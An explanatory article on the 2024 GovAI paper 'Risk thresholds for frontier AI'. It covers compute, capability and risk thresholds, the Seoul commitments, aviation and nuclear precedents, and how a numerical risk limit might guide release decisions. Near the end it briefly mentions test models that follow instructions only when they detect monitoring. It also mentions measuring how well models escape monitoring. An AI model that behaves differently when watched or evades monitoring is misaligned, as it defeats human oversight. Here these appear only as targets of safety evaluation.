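# "Risk thresholds for frontier AI" (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024)

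## What the paper asks and the three kinds of threshold it separates

Frontier AI is general-purpose AI that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. Some of these models may become able to help people commit serious crimes, such as large cyberattacks or attacks with biological weapons, so developers and governments need a rule for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release or even to keep developing. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) examines one possible rule, a limit set in advance on the amount of risk itself.

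Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung wrote *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), an AI policy research organisation, and posted it to the preprint server arXiv on 20 June 2024. Their only declared interest is that one author's spouse holds equity in a frontier AI company. GovAI's web page for the paper lists no journal.

The paper's central question is what level of risk is acceptable. Analysts can in principle use evidence to settle how much risk a given model poses, but the acceptable level also depends on values and on who has the standing to choose for everybody else. Most of the paper is about that level and how a company could use it in its decisions when nobody can yet estimate the risks well.

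### The promise made in Seoul

The question had become practical a month earlier, at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, when 16 companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai, made voluntary pledges. Under the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company was to publish a safety framework, meaning a policy on which safeguards its models need and when, before the next summit in France in early 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". The UK government stressed in its press release that, in the extreme case, a company that could not keep risks below its thresholds would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". More organisations had joined by February 2025.

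A footnote let the companies choose how to define a threshold. They could use the model's capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place, the setting in which the model operates, or some other factor, provided that somebody could check whether a model had crossed the threshold. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a forum post that reprints the text, points out that checking companies against the pledges paragraph by paragraph doesn't assess where the thresholds lie or whether the safeguards are good enough. Its writer thought both points were crucial but hard to write commitments about.

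Companies promised to go ahead only if "residual risks", the risks left once safeguards are in place, would stay below the thresholds. This makes sense if a threshold is an amount of risk, but less sense if it is a level of ability, because many safeguards leave ability unchanged. For example, a company that lets only vetted customers use a model lowers the risk without changing what the model can do.

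Governments also used the term loosely. In the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, an account of the ministers' statement at the same summit, 27 nations agree to develop shared "risk thresholds", including by agreeing when model capabilities could pose severe risks. The term therefore covered two different things in one sentence, and the paper's first contribution is to distinguish them.

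### Compute, capability and risk

Koessler and colleagues use "risk" to mean the combination of the likelihood and severity of harm. A limit needs to account for both, because a very likely harm can be trivial and a catastrophic one can be too improbable to plan for. They sort thresholds by what each one measures and what it can be used for at present.

| Threshold | What it measures | Its job | Example |
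|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Number of operations used to train the model | A first filter, to pick out models for closer scrutiny | More than 10²⁵ operations, the line in the EU's AI Act |
| Capability | What the model is able to do | The key trigger for extra safeguards | The model can give a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon |
| Risk | Estimated likelihood and severity of harm | The ideal measure, but still immature | The chance of a given amount of damage rises by more than a given number of percentage points |

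The last example is adapted from Koessler and colleagues' cybercrime illustration, in which an AI system may add at most Y percentage points to the chance that criminals use it to do economic damage of size X. X sets the severity and Y limits the increase in likelihood over some baseline. The paper uses both letters as placeholders, so the numbers here are invented. If X is a billion dollars, Y is one, and analysts put the yearly chance of such an attack at 5% without the system, then a system that raises the chance to 5.4% is within the limit and one that raises it to 6.5% is over.

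Compute and capability thresholds are useful even though risk is what one cares about, because the measures closest to harm are the hardest to take. A developer knows roughly how many operations a training run will need before it begins. Finding out what the model can do requires testing, usually once the model exists, and testers may miss an ability that a determined user later finds. Estimating risk also requires knowing how many people would want to misuse the ability, whether they could get access to it, what else they would need, and how well their targets could defend themselves.

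Those extra facts are also why capability is only a proxy for risk. A model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software falls on the same side of a capability threshold no matter who can use it or how well its targets are defended, but the risk depends on both. If its developer gives access only to a few security teams, who use it to repair the flaws, the model may cause very little harm and could even prevent some. It might also do limited damage after a wide release if defenders already patched their systems quickly. The risk is far higher if anyone with a credit card can use the model while hospitals are running old software.

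Compute is an even less direct measure of risk, because it is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. The link between compute and capability is also imprecise, since better algorithms, better data and more work after the main training run can all make a model more capable than its operation count would suggest. A developer might also spend an enormous amount of compute on a model with no dangerous abilities. That is tolerable if compute is only used as a filter, because a harmless model that is flagged only has to go through some tests, which then show that it is harmless. A rule that banned every model above some compute threshold would be much harder to defend on the same evidence.

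The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading AI developers, draws a similar distinction in its *Issue Brief* on thresholds. It treats compute as at best an initial filter and bases risk thresholds on the likelihood and magnitude of harm. Schuett later returned to the subject with co-authors at Oxford and at the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries. Their *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reported the view that different thresholds should rest on different metrics, which fits the idea that each measure suits a different purpose.

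However, these terms have no universally accepted definitions, according to an OECD article on discussions at the Paris summit, also titled *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. The article defines a capability threshold as an ability together with the safeguards it requires, but notes that others use the term only for the ability and regard the safeguards as a response to it. In their abstract, Koessler and colleagues describe capability thresholds as marking abilities beyond which a system is "deemed to pose too much risk". Given the table, this must mean too much risk without extra safeguards. Otherwise, crossing the threshold would end the project, and there would be no extra safeguards to trigger.

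These kinds of threshold are easy to confuse. In its Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, OpenAI referred to risk thresholds and graded models from "low" to "critical" risk in areas such as cybersecurity and biological weapons. But the grades described what a model could do or help somebody do, not the probability that people would be hurt or how many. In a footnote, Koessler and colleagues therefore class them as capability thresholds. A reader who sees "high risk" in such a document may well assume that somebody has estimated how much harm to expect, when the company has only committed to testing for an ability.

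### Other ways to decide that a risk is acceptable

A risk threshold is one type of risk acceptance criterion, which is any condition under which an organisation treats a risk as acceptable. Engineers and regulators have used such criteria for decades, and many of the criteria contain no fixed limit. British safety law, for instance, requires operators to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means reducing a risk until further reduction would cost grossly more than it gains. Whether a risk passes depends on what else the operator could have done to reduce it and how much that would have cost, so of two plants with the same estimated risk, one may pass and the other fail. Another approach is comparison, such as requiring a new railway system to be at least as safe as the one it replaces.

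A risk threshold is distinctive because it commits the organisation beforehand to a specific amount of risk. That makes the commitment easier for outsiders to check and harder for the organisation to bend once money is at stake. But a threshold alone gives no reason to make a system safer once it passes, even where the improvement would be cheap. ALARP provides that reason, and some industries use the two together.

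Under this broad definition, capability thresholds can also act as risk acceptance criteria. A company that releases every model below a certain capability level has accepted whatever risk those models carry, without saying how much risk that is. People who think the threshold is too high or too low therefore have no stated amount of harm to dispute.

### What the paper recommends

Koessler and colleagues address that last problem by recommending that companies define risk thresholds, to give their decisions a principled foundation, and use them to help set capability thresholds. Companies should then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding what to do with a model, rather than estimate each new model's risk, compare it with a limit and act on the result.

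A company would first choose a harm and state the highest likelihood of it that it would accept. It would then work out how capable a model, with given safeguards, would have to be before it might plausibly push the risk past that limit, and set its capability threshold at that level or somewhat lower. Under the Seoul commitments, companies are asked to explain how they decided on their thresholds. This reasoning would provide an explanation, whereas saying only that a level seemed worrying would explain little.

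Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds to "help" set capability thresholds. If estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to decide what happens to a model, they are also too unreliable to set a capability threshold on their own, so other judgement is needed. The recommendation does not extend to compute thresholds, whose only purpose is to select models for a closer look.

"Risk thresholds for frontier AI" also argues that if risk estimates become more reliable, risk thresholds should arguably play a more direct part in decisions. Its advice is for companies for now, but it holds that regulators should explore the area too, because they are ultimately "the most legitimate actors to define risk thresholds". It is odd for a company to set the limit on how much danger the public must bear, particularly when it profits from the activity.

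### What has happened to the compute filter

Of the three kinds of threshold, only compute thresholds were already in law when the paper came out. A US executive order of October 2023 required developers to report to the government on models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. The EU's AI Act set its threshold at 10²⁵.

The American compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations ended on 20 January 2025, when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 (The White House, *House Document 119-28*, 2025). California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws on frontier AI, which the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, compares in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's law of September 2025 defines a frontier model by the same 10²⁶ operations. The EU has kept its threshold of 10²⁵. It presumes that a model above this threshold poses systemic risk, though the provider may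 try to rebut the presumption, and the European Commission can also designate models below it. This is close to the role the paper gives to compute.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, reported that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes the low figures to rapid progress in algorithms. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, relayed a clarification from Anthropic that the count covers the later stages of training as well as the first. Vladimir Nesov noted there that the largest Claude models could still have used more, since Kaplan said only "most".

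So a filter at 10²⁶ operations would now miss many of the models it is meant to catch. This is worse than flagging harmless models, because a model below the threshold may never be tested. Europe's lower threshold should catch more of them, but algorithmic progress makes any fixed threshold less effective over time, and Kaplan added that many of the models used considerably less than 10²⁶. This matters little to a company that tests all its strongest models regardless of compute, but a good deal to a regulator that uses compute to decide which models to examine.

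As a better early measure than compute, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Loss reflects better algorithms as well as more compute, so it tracks capability more closely, but it still misses a lot. According to figures from Kaplan's reply, reported in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. Small gaps mean little because the test set-ups differ, but reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from rewards, evidently adds ability that pretraining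 loss doesn't measure. Kaplan also warns that limiting only pretraining could push developers to do more reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems. He would rather combine tests of what finished models can do with measures of how well they escape monitoring and how much AI development they carry out themselves.

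## Limits on risk in other industries and how to write one for AI

Koessler and colleagues had no numerical risk limits for AI to study because nobody had written one, so they reviewed rules from aviation, nuclear power, spaceflight, shipping and the transport of hazardous materials to identify the choices regulators had faced. The review was non-systematic, so it shows what kinds of limit exist but not how common each one is.

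### Aircraft and rockets

For US airliners, the limit is a probability of 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion, per flight-hour for each failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that this limit comes from an overall aim of less than one accident from system failures in 10 million flight-hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. If a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, each one is allowed a hundredth of that risk, or 10⁻⁹ per hour.

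The 10⁻⁹ figure comes from guidance rather than law. In *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), a circular on how to comply with its rule for aircraft systems, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asked manufacturers to make catastrophic failures "extremely improbable", which it quantified as 10⁻⁹. The FAA replaced that circular with *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which describes one acceptable way to comply and lets manufacturers propose others.

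The FAA also exempts some equipment from the probability requirement. For cabin safety equipment, it requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead, because it thinks evacuations can unfold in too many ways for anyone to determine the probability of the relevant failures.

Changing the scope of a risk limit can change which activities pass, even if the total risk allowed stays about the same. The FAA used to allow 30×10⁻⁶ expected casualties per rocket launch from each of three dangers: explosive debris, toxic release and the pressure wave from an explosion. In 2016 it merged these into one limit of 1×10⁻⁴ to simplify licensing. This barely changed the total allowed, which had been 9×10⁻⁵. But a launch with 60×10⁻⁶ expected casualties from debris and almost none from the other two dangers would have failed under the old limits and would pass under the new one.

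### The British band between two limits

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation considers a member of the public's yearly risk of death unacceptable above 10⁻⁴ and "broadly acceptable" below 10⁻⁶. Between those limits, the risk must be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), so a plant that poses a risk of 10⁻⁵ passes only if any further safety measure would cost grossly more than the reduction in risk is worth.

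The band spans a factor of 100, so for many plants the judgement about costs will matter more than either number. Behrens and Özcan compared four industries in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* and found that quantitative limits play a smaller role in Britain than ALARP. Operators submit a safety case, a documented argument that they have reduced the risks far enough, and the regulator judges each facility individually. Critics of this flexibility call ALARP vague and blame it for excessive caution and for stifling innovation.

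The US may drop its equivalent, "as low as reasonably achievable", from its radiation rules. Zhang (2026), in *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards*, reported that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) planned to remove the requirement but keep the scientific model behind its radiation standards. Public comments closed on 31 August 2026, and the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) lists the final rule for February 2027.

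### The American nuclear safety goals

The NRC's safety goals are the closest precedent for what Koessler and colleagues recommend, because the NRC uses them mainly to judge its own requirements rather than to license individual plants. The final policy of 1986 contains two numerical objectives:

- For an average person within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents.
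- For people within 10 miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant's operation should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other causes.

Hossein Nourbakhsh tells the history of these goals in the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025). In 2020, the NRC endorsed a method for licensing advanced reactors that expresses the two objectives as 5×10⁻⁷ and 2×10⁻⁶ per plant-year.

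Nobody can check a risk of one in two million by counting deaths, so the NRC's staff use measures of the plant itself. They want severe core damage to occur less than once in 10,000 reactor-years (10⁻⁴) and a "large early release" less than once in 100,000 (10⁻⁵). A large early release is a major escape of radioactive material before people nearby can evacuate. The staff derived the second figure by using existing risk assessments to find the frequency that would meet the objective for prompt deaths.

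An earlier attempt at this had failed. The 1986 policy proposed keeping the frequency of any "large release" below 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year but didn't define the term. The staff later found that, at that frequency, any definition would be several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives, and in 1993 the Commission let them stop trying to write one. A company that derives a capability threshold from a risk threshold could easily make a similar mistake, setting the capability threshold too strict or too loose, and might have less data to help it notice.

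The NRC mainly uses the plant measures when it considers imposing a new requirement on existing reactors. If the requirement goes beyond what the law calls adequate protection, the NRC must show that it would substantially increase safety and that the gain justifies the cost. Staff first estimate how much the requirement would reduce the frequency of core damage. A reduction of 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year or more clearly counts as substantial. Staff also consider how likely the containment, the structure that holds in radioactive material, is to fail early. Proposals that pass this screening go on to a cost-benefit analysis.

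According to a staff paper (NRC, 1998), the Commission's 1990 guidance was that the safety goals should define "how safe is safe enough". But the Commission also decided that year that risk estimates were too uncertain for numerical goals to serve as licensing requirements. Behrens and Özcan are therefore wrong that the NRC requires operators to demonstrate a core damage frequency below 10⁻⁴.

Koessler and colleagues cite the 1983 trial version of the goals, which differs from the final policy. The final policy dropped the objective for core melt, although the staff kept 10⁻⁴ as a benchmark. It also dropped a guideline that valued safety improvements at $1,000 per person-rem, a unit of radiation dose added up over a population. And it reduced the radius for the cancer objective from 50 miles to 10, so the 50-mile figure in the 2024 paper is out of date. The smaller radius makes the objective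 stricter, because the average no longer includes people who live farther away and face less risk.

The paper also calls the cancer objective a limit on societal risk, meaning the risk of many deaths at once. But the NRC's advisory committee pointed out in 1985 that the objective limits individual risk, because it doesn't depend on how many people are exposed.

The goals' omissions may matter more for AI than these details. The 1983 statement excluded sabotage and the diversion of nuclear material because there was "no basis for measuring risk in these cases". Deliberate misuse is central to the AI scenarios that worry people most, such as biological attacks and cyberattacks, so the nuclear goals offer little help with these. The goals also set no limit on land contamination. The Commission considered the matter around 2000 and again after the 2011 Fukushima accident, but left the policy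 unchanged.

### How much worse is one large accident?

Dutch nuclear regulation limits societal risk, and the limit becomes stricter faster than the death toll rises. An accident that kills 10×N people may have a yearly probability of at most 10⁻⁵/N², which is 10⁻⁵ for 10 deaths, 10⁻⁷ for 100 and 10⁻⁹ for 1,000.

| Deaths in one accident | Dutch limit, per year | Limit if it fell in proportion to deaths | Expected deaths per year at the Dutch limit |
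|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁴ |
| 100 | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁶ |

The acceptable probability is inversely proportional to the square of the number of deaths, so ten times as many deaths divides the limit by 100. Koessler and colleagues say that it falls "exponentially", but under an exponential rule each additional death would divide the limit by the same factor, and the limit would eventually fall far faster.

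If the limit fell only in proportion to the deaths, one accident that kills 1,000 people would count the same as 100 accidents that kill 10 each. Because the Dutch limit falls with the square of the deaths, it treats the single large accident as much worse. This is a value judgement, which people can defend on the grounds that a very large accident overwhelms hospitals and disrupts a whole society. If the formula were extended to a million deaths, a scale people discuss for AI, the limit would be 10⁻¹⁵ a year, and it is hard to imagine what evidence could show that a model met it.

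### What an AI limit has to specify

Suppose a regulator wants to limit deaths from AI-assisted biological attacks. Before choosing a number, it has to decide what the number will cover.

It could write one limit for all deaths that AI causes, or separate limits for biological attacks, chemical attacks and cyberattacks. A narrower limit should be stricter, other things being equal, because it covers a smaller share of the total risk. Separate limits are easier to connect to capability thresholds, which companies usually set by domain. They also suit government departments, which often hold information about only one kind of threat. But several limits that each look strict can add up to a large total, which is why the aviation figure is calculated by dividing a total.

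The period a limit covers matters in the same way. Limits in aviation apply per flight-hour, and those in nuclear power apply per reactor-year. Koessler and colleagues suggest that 12 months might suit AI because it matches the business cycle, but they note that a biological weapon can take several years to develop, so the harm might come after the period ends. AI has no equivalent of the 10-mile radius around a reactor, because companies sell their services worldwide and a cyberattack can hit almost any connected system. The limit may therefore have to cover harm anywhere.

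A risk threshold also has to define which harms count as caused by the model. At a minimum, the harm must be one that would not have happened without the model, but this test alone would include a vast number of cases in which the model contributed only slightly. One option is to count only direct effects, which would include an attack by someone who used the model but exclude harm to workers who lose their jobs to AI.

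The final decision is what baseline to measure risk against. People carried out cyberattacks before language models existed, so Koessler and colleagues would usually limit marginal risk, the increase that the AI system causes, rather than total risk. They want the increase stated in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in a common cause of death kills far more people than a 5% rise in a rare one. Where AI creates a new danger, such as a system that escapes human control, the baseline is zero and the marginal risk equals the total risk.

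### Choosing the number

Regulators have generally set risk limits in one of three ways. Some look at revealed preferences, the risks that people already accept in activities such as driving. Many copy the limits used in other industries or countries. A few weigh costs and benefits systematically.

Regulators have come to agree widely on limits for individual risk by copying one another, and many use one death per million people per year. That limit doesn't transfer well to AI. It allows a small fraction of one expected death a year among the people living around a power station, but would allow about 8,000 if applied to all eight billion people in the world.

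Industries and countries agree much less on limits for societal risk. In one survey that Koessler and colleagues cite, the acceptable yearly probability of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranges from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹¹, a 100,000-fold difference. British limits for transporting dangerous substances are at one end, and Swiss limits for fixed installations and tunnels are at the other. Both a company that wanted a lenient AI limit and a campaigner who wanted a strict one could therefore find a respectable precedent.

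Koessler and colleagues think AI may need a cost-benefit analysis because its benefits may not resemble those of any other industry. Their main example is shipping, where regulators worked out how much benefit aviation produces for each death it risks, using company revenues to measure the benefit, and applied the same ratio to ships. They chose aviation for its good statistics and excellent safety record. Revenue would be a poor measure of AI's benefits, since a scientific discovery may be worth far more to society than the developer earns from it.

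A regulator can set a looser limit where reducing risk is expensive, or it can follow the British approach, which sets an upper limit regardless of cost and takes cost into account only in the ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") band below it. The British approach seems better suited to AI, because a company could not use the expense of safeguards to argue for crossing the upper limit.

Because the risks are uncertain, a limit will sometimes block safe systems if it is strict or allow unsafe ones if it is loose. Koessler and colleagues recommend a larger margin of safety where the harm is more severe and harder to reverse. They do not say how large the margin should be, and they propose no numbers for AI.

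### Is nuclear power a fair comparison?

In February 2025 the OECD and the UK AI Security Institute held a workshop on thresholds at the Paris AI Action Summit. People from the nuclear and aviation industries took part, along with AI developers including Google DeepMind and Meta. The OECD article on the discussions contains the warning "beware the analogy". Participants cautioned against the comparison because frontier AI is new and keeps changing, so there is little data on past incidents, and because it is general-purpose, so it could cause harm in many more ways. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss limits for it.

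The NRC's history largely supports that reply. F. R. Farmer of the UK Atomic Energy Authority proposed a numerical criterion for reactors in 1967, and American regulatory staff suggested a figure of 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year for serious accidents in 1973. Nobody could check these numbers when they were proposed, because no method for calculating a reactor's overall risk existed until the *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975. The NRC took much longer to adopt safety goals. Its advisory committee called for them in 1979, shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island, and the final policy came in 1986.

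This is an argument for starting to discuss AI limits now, but not for enforcing them yet. Behrens and Özcan also favour starting early, noting that several industries adopted risk limits only after a serious accident. They would rather AI had limits before one happens. Nuclear history is less helpful in answering the objection that AI is general-purpose. A reactor was new, but it did one job in one place, and engineers could work through the ways it might fail. Koessler and colleagues want regulators to specify which harms count, which makes the problem smaller but leaves the other harms without a limit.

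### Marginal risk and the moving baseline

The choice of baseline can also undermine an otherwise sound limit. If companies compare each new model with the models already available, the baseline rises with every release.

In an invented example, the yearly chance of some attack is 5% without AI, and no release may add more than one percentage point. If each release is compared with the risk just before it, ten releases that each add 0.9 points would all pass, and the chance would reach 14%. The second release would fail if the limit applied to the total increase from the original 5%, because that increase would be 1.8 points.

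*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could make total risk grow exponentially, and calls this a "slippery slope" for open-weight models, which anyone can download. Risk would grow exponentially if each release could add a fixed percentage of the current risk, but linearly if each could add a fixed number of percentage points, as in the example. This is another reason to state the limit in absolute terms. Even linear growth becomes serious when companies release models every few weeks.

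According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's safety framework already allows the company to justify deployment by the marginal risk relative to its competitors. Koessler and colleagues had warned that if companies also included the models they expected from rivals in the baseline, each might behave recklessly partly because it assumed that the others would, but they didn't settle which baseline to use.

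One solution is to fix the baseline at a world without the technology. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses historical frequencies, past cases and expert judgement to estimate each step of an attack without language models, then estimates how much the models add. A fixed baseline keeps the total growth in risk visible, however many companies contribute to it.

The drawback of a fixed baseline is that it shows little about the effect of a single decision. If ten similar models are already available, withholding an eleventh may prevent almost no harm. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) defends marginal risk on this ground, arguing that an open model adds little risk if it only copies abilities people can already get cheaply elsewhere. But it concedes that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with such baselines. The claim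 that a release adds almost no risk is therefore often an assumption.

A regulator could use both measures, capping the total increase in risk since before the technology existed and setting a smaller limit on what each release may add. It would then have to divide the total, as aviation does. An aircraft manufacturer divides 10⁻⁷ among the systems of its own aircraft, but an AI cap would have to be divided among competing companies, none of which has the authority to set the others' shares.

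## How a risk threshold would guide decisions, and the case for and against

A company can use a risk threshold directly, by comparing each new model's estimated risk with it, or indirectly, by using it to set capability thresholds and then testing models against those. Koessler and colleagues recommend relying mainly on indirect use, but would allow direct use alongside it.

### Direct use

Most industries with risk limits use them directly to make decisions. A company estimates the risk of a planned step, such as releasing a model, and compares the estimate with the limit. If the estimate is too high, the company adds safeguards and estimates the risk again. It goes ahead only once the estimate is below the limit.

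In the simplest version, the company may choose any safeguards that lower the estimated risk. Crossing a limit can also trigger a specific duty. The company might have to tell its board or its regulator, either of which might be able to veto the release, or it might have to run more tests, perhaps with outside testers. These duties suit uncertain estimates because a false alarm then delays the product without ending it. A company can also set several limits, so that a moderate risk requires it to contact the regulator and a higher one rules out release.

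### Indirect use

A company that uses a risk threshold indirectly works back from it to a capability threshold, and can do most of this work before it has a particular model to release. It uses a risk model, which describes how risk factors, such as an AI model's abilities, could lead to harm. The risk model helps the company find the capability at which risk would exceed the risk threshold, and choose safeguards that would bring the risk back under it.

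Engineers have long drawn risk models as fault trees, which work backwards from an accident to the failures that could cause it, or as event trees, which work forwards from a first failure. Ideally, a risk model would include every pathway to harm. Koessler and colleagues accept that this is extremely difficult for AI and suggest starting with a few important scenarios. Near misses, small-scale harms and extrapolated trends can all help to quantify the risks.

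In 2024 companies were already sketching such pathways, but they mostly asked whether a capability could cause a disaster and seldom asked how likely that was. Koessler and colleagues think this can make capability thresholds too strict, since criminals may not have access to the model, or society may have strengthened its defences.

### An invented example

All the numbers here are invented. A regulator says that a model may add at most 0.01 successful cyberattacks on infrastructure a year, or one a century. Attackers make 10 attempts a year, of which 0.1% succeed without the model and 1% would succeed with its help. The calculation is:

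added attacks per year = attempts × share of attempts that get help × increase in success rate

If every attacker gets help, the model adds 10 × 0.9% = 0.09 attacks a year, nine times the limit. The company finds the capability threshold by working backwards from the limit. With 10 attempts a year, raising the success rate by 0.1 percentage points reaches the limit, so the threshold is the level of capability at which the model would raise the success rate to 0.2%.

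The model is well above that, so the company adds safeguards, such as identity checks and filters, which deny the model's help to 90% of attempts.

| Attempts per year | Share that get help | Added attacks per year | Within the limit of 0.01? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 0.09 | No |
| 10 | 10% | 0.009 | Yes |
| 100 | 10% | 0.09 | No |

The last two rows have the same model and safeguards and differ only in the number of attempts, which a company may know little about. With 100 attempts, the safeguards would have to stop about 99% of them, and the capability threshold would drop from 0.2% to 0.11%. The model could also increase the number of attempts by making attacks cheap enough to attract new criminals.

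For this reason, Koessler and colleagues want risk estimates to inform decisions but not determine them. A company should also draw on expert judgement and on principles of safe design, such as having several independent safeguards so that no single failure is disastrous. Using the risk threshold directly also provides a check on capability thresholds, which can go out of date. Suppose the company set its capability threshold at a 0.2% success rate and attempts then rose to 100 a year. A model that raised the success rate to 0.19% would stay below the capability threshold but, without safeguards, would add 0.09 attacks a year.

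Koessler and colleagues would let a company keep a capability threshold that its own risk estimates suggest is too loose, if the capability has substantial benefits or the company has good reasons to distrust the estimates. A company that wants to release a model will usually be able to make one of those arguments. The risk threshold would then have little effect unless the company had to justify its decision to somebody who could reject it.

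### The arguments for a limit

Koessler and colleagues give five reasons to have risk thresholds at all:

- They concern harm to society itself, whereas a compute or capability threshold can catch models that are harmless.
- They allow a company to treat different dangers consistently. If it counts expected deaths from both cyberattacks and biological weapons, it can hold both to the same standard and spend its safety budget accordingly.
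- They connect estimates to decisions, so that a company doesn't commission a risk assessment and then ignore it.
- They settle what is acceptable before the results come in, when a company has less reason to excuse a risky model.
- They leave the choice of safeguards open. A regulator needn't write today's immature methods into law, and companies have a reason to invent better and cheaper ones.

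Consistency is a weaker argument for risk thresholds than it seems, because a company could get the same benefit from risk estimates alone, as Koessler and colleagues concede. Letting companies choose their own safeguards also gives the regulator more work, since it has to check each company's estimates and may need to produce its own.

The advice also conflicts somewhat with the reasons given for it. A limit stops a company from ignoring an estimate, or excusing an unfavorable one, only to the extent that the limit is binding. If the company can weigh the limit against other considerations, it regains much of the freedom the limit was supposed to remove. A duty to notify the regulator seems the best compromise, because it can be strict even when the underlying estimate is unreliable.

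### The objections and the replies

The main objection is that nobody can estimate these risks well. There have been few incidents to learn from, the worst outcomes are rare, and researchers don't understand very well how AI systems work or why they fail. The relevant knowledge is also divided between companies, which know what their models can do and how customers use them, and governments, which have the intelligence on who might want to attack and how vulnerable the targets are. Koessler and colleagues largely accept this objection, so they give estimates a limited role. They advise companies and regulators to practise estimating, find out how far they can trust the results, and collect data on near misses and small harms.

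Critics also compare AI to electricity, which has so many uses that its producers can't foresee or take responsibility for all the consequences. The reply is that courts routinely face this problem and don't hold people liable for everything they help to cause, and regulators can likewise specify which effects count. Koessler and colleagues think limits on developers make the most sense where a single event could do enormous harm and no other company stands between the developer and the victim.

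A limit may also tempt companies to produce low estimates. In the invented example, a company that wanted to pass would only have to assume 10 attempts instead of 100, and few outsiders could prove it wrong. Setting a limit in advance may therefore shift motivated reasoning from what risk is acceptable to how large the risk is. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates or require companies to use more assessors, including outsiders. Companies could also divide the estimate among assessors. One might estimate how much a model helps with the idea for a biological weapon, and others how much it helps with acquiring, growing, formulating and releasing the agent. This makes it harder for any one assessor to steer the total, although somebody still has to choose the steps and combine the answers.

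The last objection is that people disagree about values, such as how much to spend to save a life, how much future generations matter and how cautious to be when the facts are unclear. Koessler and colleagues answer that companies already make these choices, without saying so, whenever they release a model. They conclude that the public discussion should start early because it will be slow.

### A stricter proposal

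Under the GovAI paper's advice, a developer can go ahead even if nobody knows how large the risk is, provided that its capability thresholds and safeguards are adequate. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) would put the burden of proof on developers of high-risk systems. Regulators would set a limit for each category of risk, and these developers would have to show that their activities keep the risk below it.

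Wasil and colleagues give example limits of 1 in 100,000 for biological weapons and for widespread loss of control over AI, and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock. These are only illustrations, and a regulator could not enforce them as they stand because they have no time period.

Developers would have to provide evidence beyond a calculation. It could come from a model's outputs, internal workings and training, and from the company's information security, safety culture and ability to respond to emergencies. In one proposed test, developers would receive perhaps 100 models, some of which follow instructions only when they detect monitoring. They would have to identify these by examining the models' internals, using only cases in which all the models behave identically. Success would be good evidence that the developers can detect deception, but nobody knows how to convert that evidence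 into a probability of 1 in 100,000.

Both proposals therefore have to deal with the same lack of knowledge about the risks. *Affirmative safety* would have the developer accept delays, whereas the GovAI paper's advice would expose the public to more risk. Wasil and colleagues cite nuclear power as a precedent for their approach. But American nuclear regulators, who had far better data, treated their numerical safety goals as aims and not as licensing requirements, which is closer to what Koessler and colleagues recommend.

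### Can anyone estimate AI risk yet?

Since 2024 researchers have proposed several ways to produce better estimates. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, started from the method that nuclear engineers use to break an accident into a sequence of events and estimate the chance of each. Assessors place likelihood and severity in broad bands, each of which might span a factor of ten, so they don't have to give exact probabilities.

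To avoid considering only widely discussed dangers, assessors work through a system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, its access to tools and its surroundings, and the parts of society it could affect. They take one feature at a time, imagine it at its highest plausible level while everything else stays the same, and ask what harm becomes possible. Then they trace the pathways from the feature to the harm and back, and write down their assumptions. The method favours breadth, on the principle that "a mediocre answer to the right question" is often more useful than an excellent answer to the wrong one.

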